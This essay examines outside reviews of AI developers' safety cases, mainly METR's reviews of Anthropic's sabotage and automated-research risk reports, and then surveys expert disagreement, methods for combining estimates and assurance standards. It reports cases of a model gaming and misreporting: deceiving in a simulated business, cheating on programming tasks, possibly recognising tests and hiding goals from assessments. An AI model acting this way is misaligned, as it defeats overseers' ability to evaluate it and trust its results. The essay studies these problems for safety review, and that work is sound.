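Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every objection. They thought more time and discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements, but published anyway because they didn't want to wait for consensus on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions".

Publishing the objections alongside the report, instead of prolonging the argument, was probably the right decision. The report's evidence mostly stopped at 20 August, and by the time Anthropic finished editing on 26 October, it had newer models that the report didn't cover. Further argument would have produced more agreement, but about an older model. Publishing the objections also resembles the "deliberative acceptance" that Beatty and Moore recommend, where a group lets a position stand and reports accurately who still disagrees. But the decision was easy because the pilot was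 practice for a future requirement under Anthropic's scaling policy, and no release depended on the result. If one had, the company would have needed a way to decide which objections it had to answer before the release.

### March 2026: could Opus 4.6 hide its goals?

Anthropic's next sabotage report was about Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR received it on 11 February 2026, asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report. In the version of its review that covers the revised report, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it rated Anthropic's four general claims as follows:

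| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits and the company's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

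METR agreed that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals and found no evidence of them. The two organizations disagreed about what could be concluded from this, because METR was uncertain how much it meant.

METR had two main reasons for its doubt. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. Outside testers had seen Opus 4.6 act deceptively while running a simulated vending business, although the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warns that it used different set-ups and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 percent of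 runs.

None of this looks like a plan to cause a catastrophe, and METR described the behaviours that the assessment missed as low in severity. But the assessment might also have missed something worse. Anthropic could reply that cheating on a programming task is common and easy to spot, so little can be inferred from it about a rare and carefully hidden goal. METR claimed only that the cheating was weak evidence that training had left some misaligned goals in the model, and a reason not to treat the assessment as comprehensive.

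Another major objection from METR was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which became the focus of the May review. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", because Anthropic's case did not depend entirely on the assessment. It lowered its rating from "agree" to "mostly agree" on only three of the eight routes to harm, where Anthropic's argument did rely on the assessment. METR said it was also more confident because of evidence from outside the report, namely that Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities.

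Anthropic's 2026 report also left out two things that were in the 2025 report. The first was leaks of the company's secrets, which Anthropic had described as the route to harm it was least able to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe. METR still agreed that the eight remaining routes were enough to judge the overall risk. The second was an assumption that Anthropic had said its argument depended on, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. METR wanted this assumption restored because the argument about sabotage at other companies would be much weaker without it.

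Anthropic privately told METR about flaws in one of its own experiments, which tested whether a model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It said Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught.

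### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The third review concerned a different danger. If a model could do scientific research by itself, it might greatly speed up work in dangerous fields, including the development of AI. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the chance of this leading to a catastrophe was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. The argument was short:

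1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research, and is not very close to doing so.
2. Anthropic understands AI research better than other fields, and uses it as an early warning for them.
3. The risk from automated research is therefore low for the time being.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the first step but was "Uncertain" whether that step was enough to establish the conclusion. METR thought models would probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this. METR also didn't think a model had to automate research fully to be dangerous. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if humans still chose the direction.

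The evidence for the first step was also weak. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. METR found several faults with this evidence.

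**The lowest answer option was too broad.** An employee who doubted that the model could replace a researcher could choose nothing lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether sixteen people each thought the chance was 40 percent or 1 in 1,000. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

**Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers.** Three of the 16 had at first said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case,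 but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without any pressure, the procedure would have missed an overly reassuring answer from any of the other 11 who had misread the question.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic got in touch. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as negative. METR thought it would be accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not directly answer. This affected only one of the 16 answers, but that person's original answer had been alarming. METR had repeated the mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones.

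**The survey's wording suggested an answer.** Its title named the capability level it was supposed to help rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue.

METR also doubted that the employees could answer well, however carefully Anthropic phrased the question. METR's controlled trials of AI tools had made it sceptical of what people say about how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most a model could achieve from people who hadn't used it for long.

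METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Anthropic privately gave it more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR didn't think this was enough either. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded METR, along with months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would have requested much more information from Anthropic and might have graded some of the issues as critical.

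### How much can months of public use show?

METR relied on public use in both of its 2026 reviews, but this is much better evidence in May than in March. Suppose Bell starts with a 5 percent chance that Opus 4.6 can automate research. Thousands of people would love to make it do so, and she thinks that there is a 90 percent chance that somebody would have succeeded and said so by now. Nobody has, so her estimate falls to

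(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5 percent

Suppose she also starts with a 5 percent chance that the model has a dangerous hidden goal. A model that is good at hiding might behave well for months, so she thinks such a goal would have had only a 10 percent chance of being discovered. The same quiet months lower her estimate only to about 4.5 percent.

Evidence from public use also comes too late for the decision that a safety case is supposed to inform. An official who had to approve the release of Opus 4.6 could not have used this evidence, because it didn't exist until the model was released. METR's agreement in May shows that an outside expert thought the model was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic had good enough reasons when it wrote its report in February. METR's verdict also didn't apply to the more capable Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic would need new evidence.

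A developer that expects to rely on evidence from public use could plan for it by releasing a model to a few customers first and saying in advance what would count as a bad sign. It would then have to admit that its safety case before the release was incomplete.

### Do fewer issues mean a better case?

Anthropic revised each report in response to METR's comments, and METR had fewer objections afterwards. The figures for 2026 in this table come from counting the issues that METR lists:

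| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| After revision | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The May figures are the easiest to interpret because METR removed only two issues between its original and updated reviews. The significant issue was the missing survey answer, and the minor one was that Anthropic slightly overstated the survey's findings by leaving out the word "modest" when describing improvements to the model's tools. METR wrote the updated review before Anthropic had made either change, expecting it to make both.

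METR's original review reported a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and its updated review reported none. In both versions, METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but said the report didn't adequately support it. The updated review listed fewer issues because the report had become more accurate, but Anthropic's evidence was slightly weaker, since the corrected survey result had 15 reassuring answers instead of 16.

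The improvement in March was more substantial. In its first version, Anthropic assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. METR objected in its review that other stages of training could produce them too. After the revision, METR dropped the objection and raised its rating of the claim about training from "mostly agree" to "agree". This was the only one of the 15 rated claims on which METR's level of agreement changed.

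Reviewers withdrew other objections for reasons that readers can't check. METR had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private, so readers of the public report have only METR's word that the explanation was good.

Reviewers also risk losing their independence when they help develop the case. METR's staff discussed the drafts with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel for weeks, suggested changes, and then had to assess a report that contained their own suggestions. Most people find it hard to criticise a document they helped improve, and they may feel obliged to reward an author who listened.

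The three reviews give little sign that contact with the developer made METR more lenient. METR's lowest rating for agreement went from "mostly agree" in October to "uncertain" in March, and in May it said the report was inadequate. However, newer models are more capable and harder to vouch for, so we don't know how harsh a reviewer with no contact would have been.

METR has made it easier for readers to judge for themselves. In October, it published only the number of issues in the earlier version of its review and mentioned that some of the final issues were new, so readers can't tell exactly which objections Anthropic had answered. In 2026, it published reviews of both versions of each report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the first version, and gave the same advice in May. That is sensible because the first version shows what Anthropic thought was good enough before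 getting outside help.

Keeping reviewers at a distance also has drawbacks. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case on scheming had little contact with the company and had to guess what parts of the case meant. A compromise would be to have one team work closely with the developer and someone who took no part in the revisions grade the final case.

### How independent was METR?

METR had unusually good access for the two sabotage reviews. It received the unredacted reports, drafts of the internal reviews, and answers to its questions, and it could comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. In its March review, METR approved of all five redactions but thought Anthropic should have described one differently and could have published some of the information in another with little downside. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*,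 METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic.

This access required a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic check each review before publication. In October 2025, METR understood informally that the check was only meant to protect confidential information. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process didn't alter its conclusions or tone. In 2026, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication but didn't use it. METR rephrased one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5, and made no such change in May.

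Anthropic allowed METR to publish a review that called Anthropic's report inadequate, but this doesn't show that the veto did no harm, because the public sees only the reviews that a developer approves. METR had a partial safeguard, since Anthropic allowed it to say publicly, at any point, that it was carrying out a review. If METR had announced one and then published nothing, people would have noticed. A veto can also influence a review without being used, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften the wording before anyone objects. METR says it wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

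The reviews also depended on Anthropic being honest. METR made two of its most important discoveries, the pressure on the model's written reasoning and the missing survey answer, by asking a good question to which Anthropic supplied the damaging fact. That speaks well of Anthropic and suggests that a cooperative review can improve a safety case. But we can't tell from this whether METR would have found either problem at a company that wanted to hide it.

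*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* raised a further problem, which no contract can solve. Anthropic described only roughly how strong each piece of evidence was, which left "a lot of wiggle room" to disagree about how strong the evidence was overall. The paper doubted that such an imprecise process could provide much confidence if the model might be trying to manipulate the results.

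### METR's own report and Anthropic's August report

Someone reviewing another person's argument mostly answers the questions that person chose. METR made its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It covered the risk between 16 February and 16 March from AI agents that these companies use internally. METR examined what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

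The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see non-public evidence. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, says that METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. This is clearly better than a general veto. METR also stated that, except where the report says otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, which gives readers some idea of how much METR knew that they can't read.

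METR's tests for the report strengthened one of its doubts about Opus 4.6. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. In March, METR had reported only that it cheated in more than 10 percent of runs on a different set of tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but how often a model misbehaves may depend heavily on how difficult its tasks are, so an assessment that used only easier tasks could miss most of the misbehavior.

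*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), another outside evaluation, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed cases. This supports Anthropic's view, though a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Trust had not done so and thinks it should at least do so next time. The power to request a review doesn't make a report more reliable if the Trust doesn't use it. The timing was also unfortunate because, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment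 risk after a series of cyber incidents.

Anthropic also acknowledged gaps in its monitoring but described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. rud.is calls the redaction reasonable but still a notable loss of transparency. Publishing the details could help someone exploit the weaknesses, so this is the kind of claim that an outside reviewer with full access could check on the public's behalf.

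The change of rating also shows how quickly a record of public use without incidents can go out of date. METR had good reason to count the uneventful months after Opus 4.6's release in that model's favour. By August, Anthropic was assessing newer models and had incidents to explain, so a reviewer could no longer rely on the same evidence.

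## Does exchanging arguments and estimates bring experts closer together?

METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts, questions and answers for weeks in early 2026, but METR was still uncertain afterwards whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals. That exchange involved only one reviewer and one developer, but in 2023 a larger group of experts and forecasters spent two months considering each other's arguments about AI risk, and their estimates hardly changed.

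### What do AI experts disagree about?

In 2024, AISI listed some questions on which researchers disagreed widely:

- Will capable enough models try to get around their developers' controls?
- Can people supervise models more capable than themselves if other models help them?
- Can developers use mathematical proofs to make frontier models safe?
- Will progress level off before severe risks appear?

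AISI was also unsure how much structure a safety case should have. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever format the developer used.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to four of the statements are below, where "AGI" means an AI system that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

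| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across all three groups, 77 percent agreed with the last statement and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. A reader could count those people as worried or as sceptical, depending on which answer they look at.

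Field found that respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that humans can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better communication should start by explaining such concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about them, so a lack of knowledge may not be causing the scepticism. The sample was also small. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and about ten of the participants were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

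The wording of a survey can make experts look more or less worried. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half said 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In a summer 2024 survey reported by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, more than 4,000 researchers were asked which one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. Both results can be right, because someone might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

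O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because they think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. This is a reasonable complaint about opinion surveys, but a safety reviewer has to give a probability, because an official couldn't tell from a list of her worries whether the risk from Heron is above or below the limit. She can give a range instead of a single number.

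Disagreements about facts should be easier to resolve by exchanging arguments than disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It traces disputes about existential risk mainly to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than to moral differences. If that holds for experts in general, long, careful discussion should help them agree.

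### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The study followed up a 2022 tournament in which, as Hadshar describes, 80 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events) and 89 experts deliberated in four stages. The tournament revealed large disagreements between the two groups.

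The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the details of the 2023 experiment. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Their median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe were:

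| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 25% |
| After | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. That group's odds were about 333 times the other group's at the start and 208 times at the end, a reduction of only 8 percent on a logarithmic scale. Even this may overstate the effect of the discussion, since many participants did not say the arguments had changed their minds.

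Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The sceptics were still sceptical after learning the concepts, which counts somewhat against Field's hope that explaining the concepts would bring people closer to agreement.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5 percent. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Progress on many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

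Strong cruxes were unsurprisingly hard to find. Someone who reasons consistently with probabilities can't expect her own estimate to fall, on average, when an answer arrives, because then she should lower it now. If Bell and Novak both expect the answer to a question to close most of the gap between their estimates, each must expect the other to do nearly all of the moving. The two groups also wanted to know different things, so answering one group's questions would often not change the other's estimates. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

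The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. This long-run agreement is of little use to a reviewer judging the risk from one model over the next year.

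Some of the disagreement came from very general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as humans did with many large mammals. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this difference in trust might follow from the positions themselves, since people who predict a break with history need an argument for it, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record.

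This difference could affect how sceptics and concerned reviewers read a safety case, which is also an argument with many steps. A sceptic who already thinks the risk is low may approve the system despite distrusting the argument, while a concerned reviewer may take the argument more seriously and still reject the system.

The experiment was a particularly hard test because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their disagreement and asked them about the rest of the century. Two reviewers of one system would usually start closer together and could test it. The participants gave their estimates in 2023, so the figures don't show what either group would say about current models. But the experiment shows that people can spend weeks on a disagreement, understand each other and still barely change their estimates, so a panel should plan for that possibility.

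### How can a panel combine its estimates?

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts influence one another without meeting. Each expert writes down an estimate, usually with reasons, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their estimates, repeating the process until the answers settle or they reach a fixed number of rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, but experts may still move towards the middle just because they have seen what the others answered.

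In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the method with a language model in place of people. They gave 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in rounds until the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points, with a maximum of five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

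Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, though. If 30 percent of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says "30 percent" for every event is perfectly calibrated. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, so some of its advantage may have come from hedging.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning a safety case template for cyberattacks. It gave seven of them a probability between 62 and 73 percent, and gave 19 percent to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, and the researchers value this reproducibility. But 50 copies of one model can share a blind spot, and repeating the exercise may just repeat it. The final average also gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed less between rounds, a rule that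 would reduce the influence of an expert who changed her mind after hearing a good argument.

One result suggests that a panel should also report how much its members disagreed. When the copies disagreed more about a Metaculus question, their combined answer was more often wrong, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

Roger Cooke's method, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. It has four steps:

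1. An analyst collects questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst does, or soon will.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low figure, and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one.
3. The analyst scores each expert for calibration and for how narrow the ranges are.
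4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops anyone whose calibration is too poor, and takes a weighted average of the answers to the real question.

Suppose Novak and Bell answer 20 test questions. One true value falls below Bell's range, one falls above it, and nine fall within it on each side of her middle figure. These results are ideal, so her calibration score is 1. Novak is overconfident. Three true values fall below his range, three fall above it, and seven fall within it on each side of his middle figure. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance only about one time in ten, so his calibration score is about 0.1. If his narrower ranges give him twice Bell's precision score, his weight is about 0.2 to her 1, and her opinion makes up about 83 percent of the average.

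For AI systems, it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. Heron's developer could ask reviewers to predict how many of 50 planted accounts its monitoring team will catch, and have the answer within a week. But a reviewer who predicts this well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a model is hiding a dangerous goal. The Forecasting Research Institute has the same problem with its experiment. By 2030 it will know which group made better short-term forecasts, but it leaves open how far to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

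Earthquake specialists have a procedure for weighing rival models without aiming for a single answer. In the 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants produced very different results for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined why, and in 1997 it attributed much of the difference to how the studies had used their experts. In the more demanding versions of the procedure it recommended, the project team first works out which questions affect the hazard most and gives all the experts the same data. Specialists then argue for rival models at a workshop and question one another. Evaluators, who have to set aside any model they favour, decide how much weight to give each one. The team calculates provisional results, and the experts challenge them at another workshop. A separate panel observes and reviews the whole process.

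The result is a probability distribution that should cover the whole range of views that informed specialists could defend. The experts have to agree that the distribution fairly represents what their field knows, but they can still disagree about which model is right.

For Heron, the evaluators would ask how much weight to give the view that it held back in the tests, and would keep both possibilities in the final result. A full study can take years, which is too slow for most AI releases. Earthquake specialists also have more years of data and agree more on which models are defensible. AI reviewers could still separate the roles, so that the person who argues for an interpretation isn't the only one who decides how much weight it gets.

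Here is what a panel can lose by averaging. Two panels of five reviewers estimate the annual chance of a serious break-in with Heron:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Individual estimates | 0.8% from all five | 0.01% from four, 4% from one |
| Average | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Median | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Suppose a break-in would cost $1 billion and Heron brings $10 million in benefits a year, so the official will tolerate a risk of up to 1 percent. If each panel reports only its average, the official releases Heron either way and expects a net gain of about $2 million a year.

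The dissenter on the second panel thinks that Heron held back. Suppose one more test would show for certain whether she is right. If the official gives each reviewer's opinion equal weight, there is a one in five chance that she is. If she is wrong, the official releases Heron and expects a net gain of $9.9 million. If she is right, the official doesn't release Heron and gains nothing. The expected gain with the test is therefore about $7.9 million, which makes the test worth paying nearly $6 million for. The test would be worth nothing to the first panel if none of its members thinks the result would change the estimate. An official who hears only "0.8 percent" can't tell which panel it came from, and one who hears only the median wouldn't know that anyone was worried.

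### Can a number express confidence in a whole safety case?

Reviewers could also exchange estimates for each part of a safety case and calculate how confident to be in the whole. Graydon and Holloway found that all 12 methods they examined could give implausible results, which is a reason to be wary of such calculations. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried two simple methods, from Assurance 2.0, on part of the cyberattack template. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It depended on seven components: three lower claims backed by evidence, a side-claim for each, and another side-claim to join them.

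One calculation multiplies the probabilities of all seven components, assuming they are independent. The other starts from 100 percent and subtracts the doubt about each component, which gives a lower limit however the doubts are related. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the first method gave a confidence of 20 percent and the second a negative number, which the researchers rounded up to zero. To reach 95 percent by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3 percent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for claims about what people will do. They point out that several lines of support for the same claim might give better results.

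These methods turn small disagreements about components into large ones about the whole claim. If Novak gives each of seven components 99.3 percent and Bell gives each one 95 percent, they would probably feel that they almost agreed. But multiplying the components gives Novak about 95 percent for the whole claim and Bell about 70 percent.

They could also be talking about different quantities. A developer might claim with 60 percent confidence that Heron poses no risk, or with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk is at most 1 percent. A reviewer who reports "95 percent" has to say whether the figure is part of the claim or describes the strength of the argument for it.

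Measures of the strength of evidence can also mislead when experts start with different levels of confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe one that subtracts the probability of a claim before the evidence from its probability afterwards. In the earlier example of a clean audit, Bell became about nine percentage points more confident that Heron had no hidden fault, while Novak gained less than one point because he was almost certain already. By this measure, the audit was about ten times stronger evidence for Bell, although she thought it would find only half of all faults and he thought it would find 90 percent. To compare their opinions of the audit, they should exchange likelihood ratios or detection rates.

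Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying could improve a safety case. That seems right, because a reviewer who has to choose between 95 and 99.3 percent may notice that she has no evidence for either.

### Is agreement a sign that reviewers are right?

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement as a substitute when nobody knows the correct answer. Its case study is of government tenders, where companies bid for public contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently and then discuss any differences. In the pilot, an AI system based on GPT-4o replaced one of them.

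Bids have no official correct scores, so Lee and colleagues argued that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. They prepared 200 synthetic tenders and measured how often each pair of reviewers was inconsistent. The rate was 3.0 percent for two humans and 2.8 percent for a human with the AI system. Both were below the 5 percent limit, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

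If each tender counted simply as consistent or inconsistent, the difference of 0.2 points would amount to less than half a tender out of 200. The result is also less certain than it looks, because on the same assumption even five inconsistent tenders out of 200 would leave the exact 95 percent upper bound slightly above the 5 percent limit.

A bigger sample would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewers were right. If two reviewers each decide whether a bid meets the requirements, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. A disagreement rate of 3 percent therefore means that their error rates average at least 1.5 percent. It doesn't set an upper limit, because both could be wrong about every bid they agree on.

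Lower disagreement can even be a bad sign. The second reviewer is there partly to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first official misjudges 10 of the 200 bids:

| Second reviewer | Repeats the official's mistakes | Adds new mistakes | Disagreements | Total mistakes by second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| AI system | 9 | 4 | 5 | 13 |

The AI system disagrees with the official less often than the human does, yet it makes more mistakes and catches only one of the official's errors, compared with the human's four. Lee and colleagues sensibly avoided training the system on past tender decisions, because it might then have agreed with officials just by copying their habits. But GPT-4o had already learned from a lot of human writing and used the same scoring rules as the officials, so it could still share some of their errors.

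Reviewers can also agree often by chance if they nearly always give the same answer. Suppose Novak and Bell each approve 95 percent of safety cases at random. They will agree about 90.5 percent of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 97 percent of cases and would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, kappa is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when almost every published case concludes that the risk is low. But two reviewers who always make the same mistakes can have a kappa of 1.

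Synthetic cases could help solve this problem, because their writers decide what the right answer is. Lee and colleagues could have written some bids that clearly broke a compulsory rule and counted how many each reviewer caught. Researchers could do the same with safety cases by planting ten flaws in one, such as a missing warrant or a test of the wrong version of the model, and giving it to several reviewers who work separately. Planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of, but researchers could still measure accuracy separately from agreement. Two reviewers who found the same four flaws would agree completely and miss the other six. If each found a different five, they would have found all ten between them without agreeing on any.

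## What do standards and laws do when reviewers still disagree?

After two months of discussion, the sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment were almost as far apart as when they began. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft face similar disagreements and have to act before they are resolved, so they decide in advance who has to be convinced. That person can accept a safety case that some reviewers reject, or refuse one that most of them support.

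### What do assurance standards require?

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is a standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases. It requires a top-level claim, evidence, an argument connecting the two, and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirements for their quality, so Heron's developer could meet the standard with a weak argument that had all the required parts. The standard makes cases easier to compare, but someone still has to judge how good they are.

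UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, is more demanding. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the author to consider. The manufacturer also has to choose measurements that would expose a false claim, and keep taking them once the cars are on the road. An independent assessor has to review the case. But UL 4600 sets no minimum level of safety for the car, and a finding that the case conforms to the standard is not permission to sell the car.

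British nuclear licensing makes it clearest who gives permission. Nobody may run a nuclear power station without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The standard licence conditions require the operator to produce and assess its own safety cases and to appoint a nuclear safety committee to advise it. The operator may reject the committee's advice, but must then notify the regulator and give its reasons. The regulator can withhold consent for important steps or order the operator to shut a plant down. So even when the committee fails to persuade the operator, its objection reaches a regulator that can act on it.

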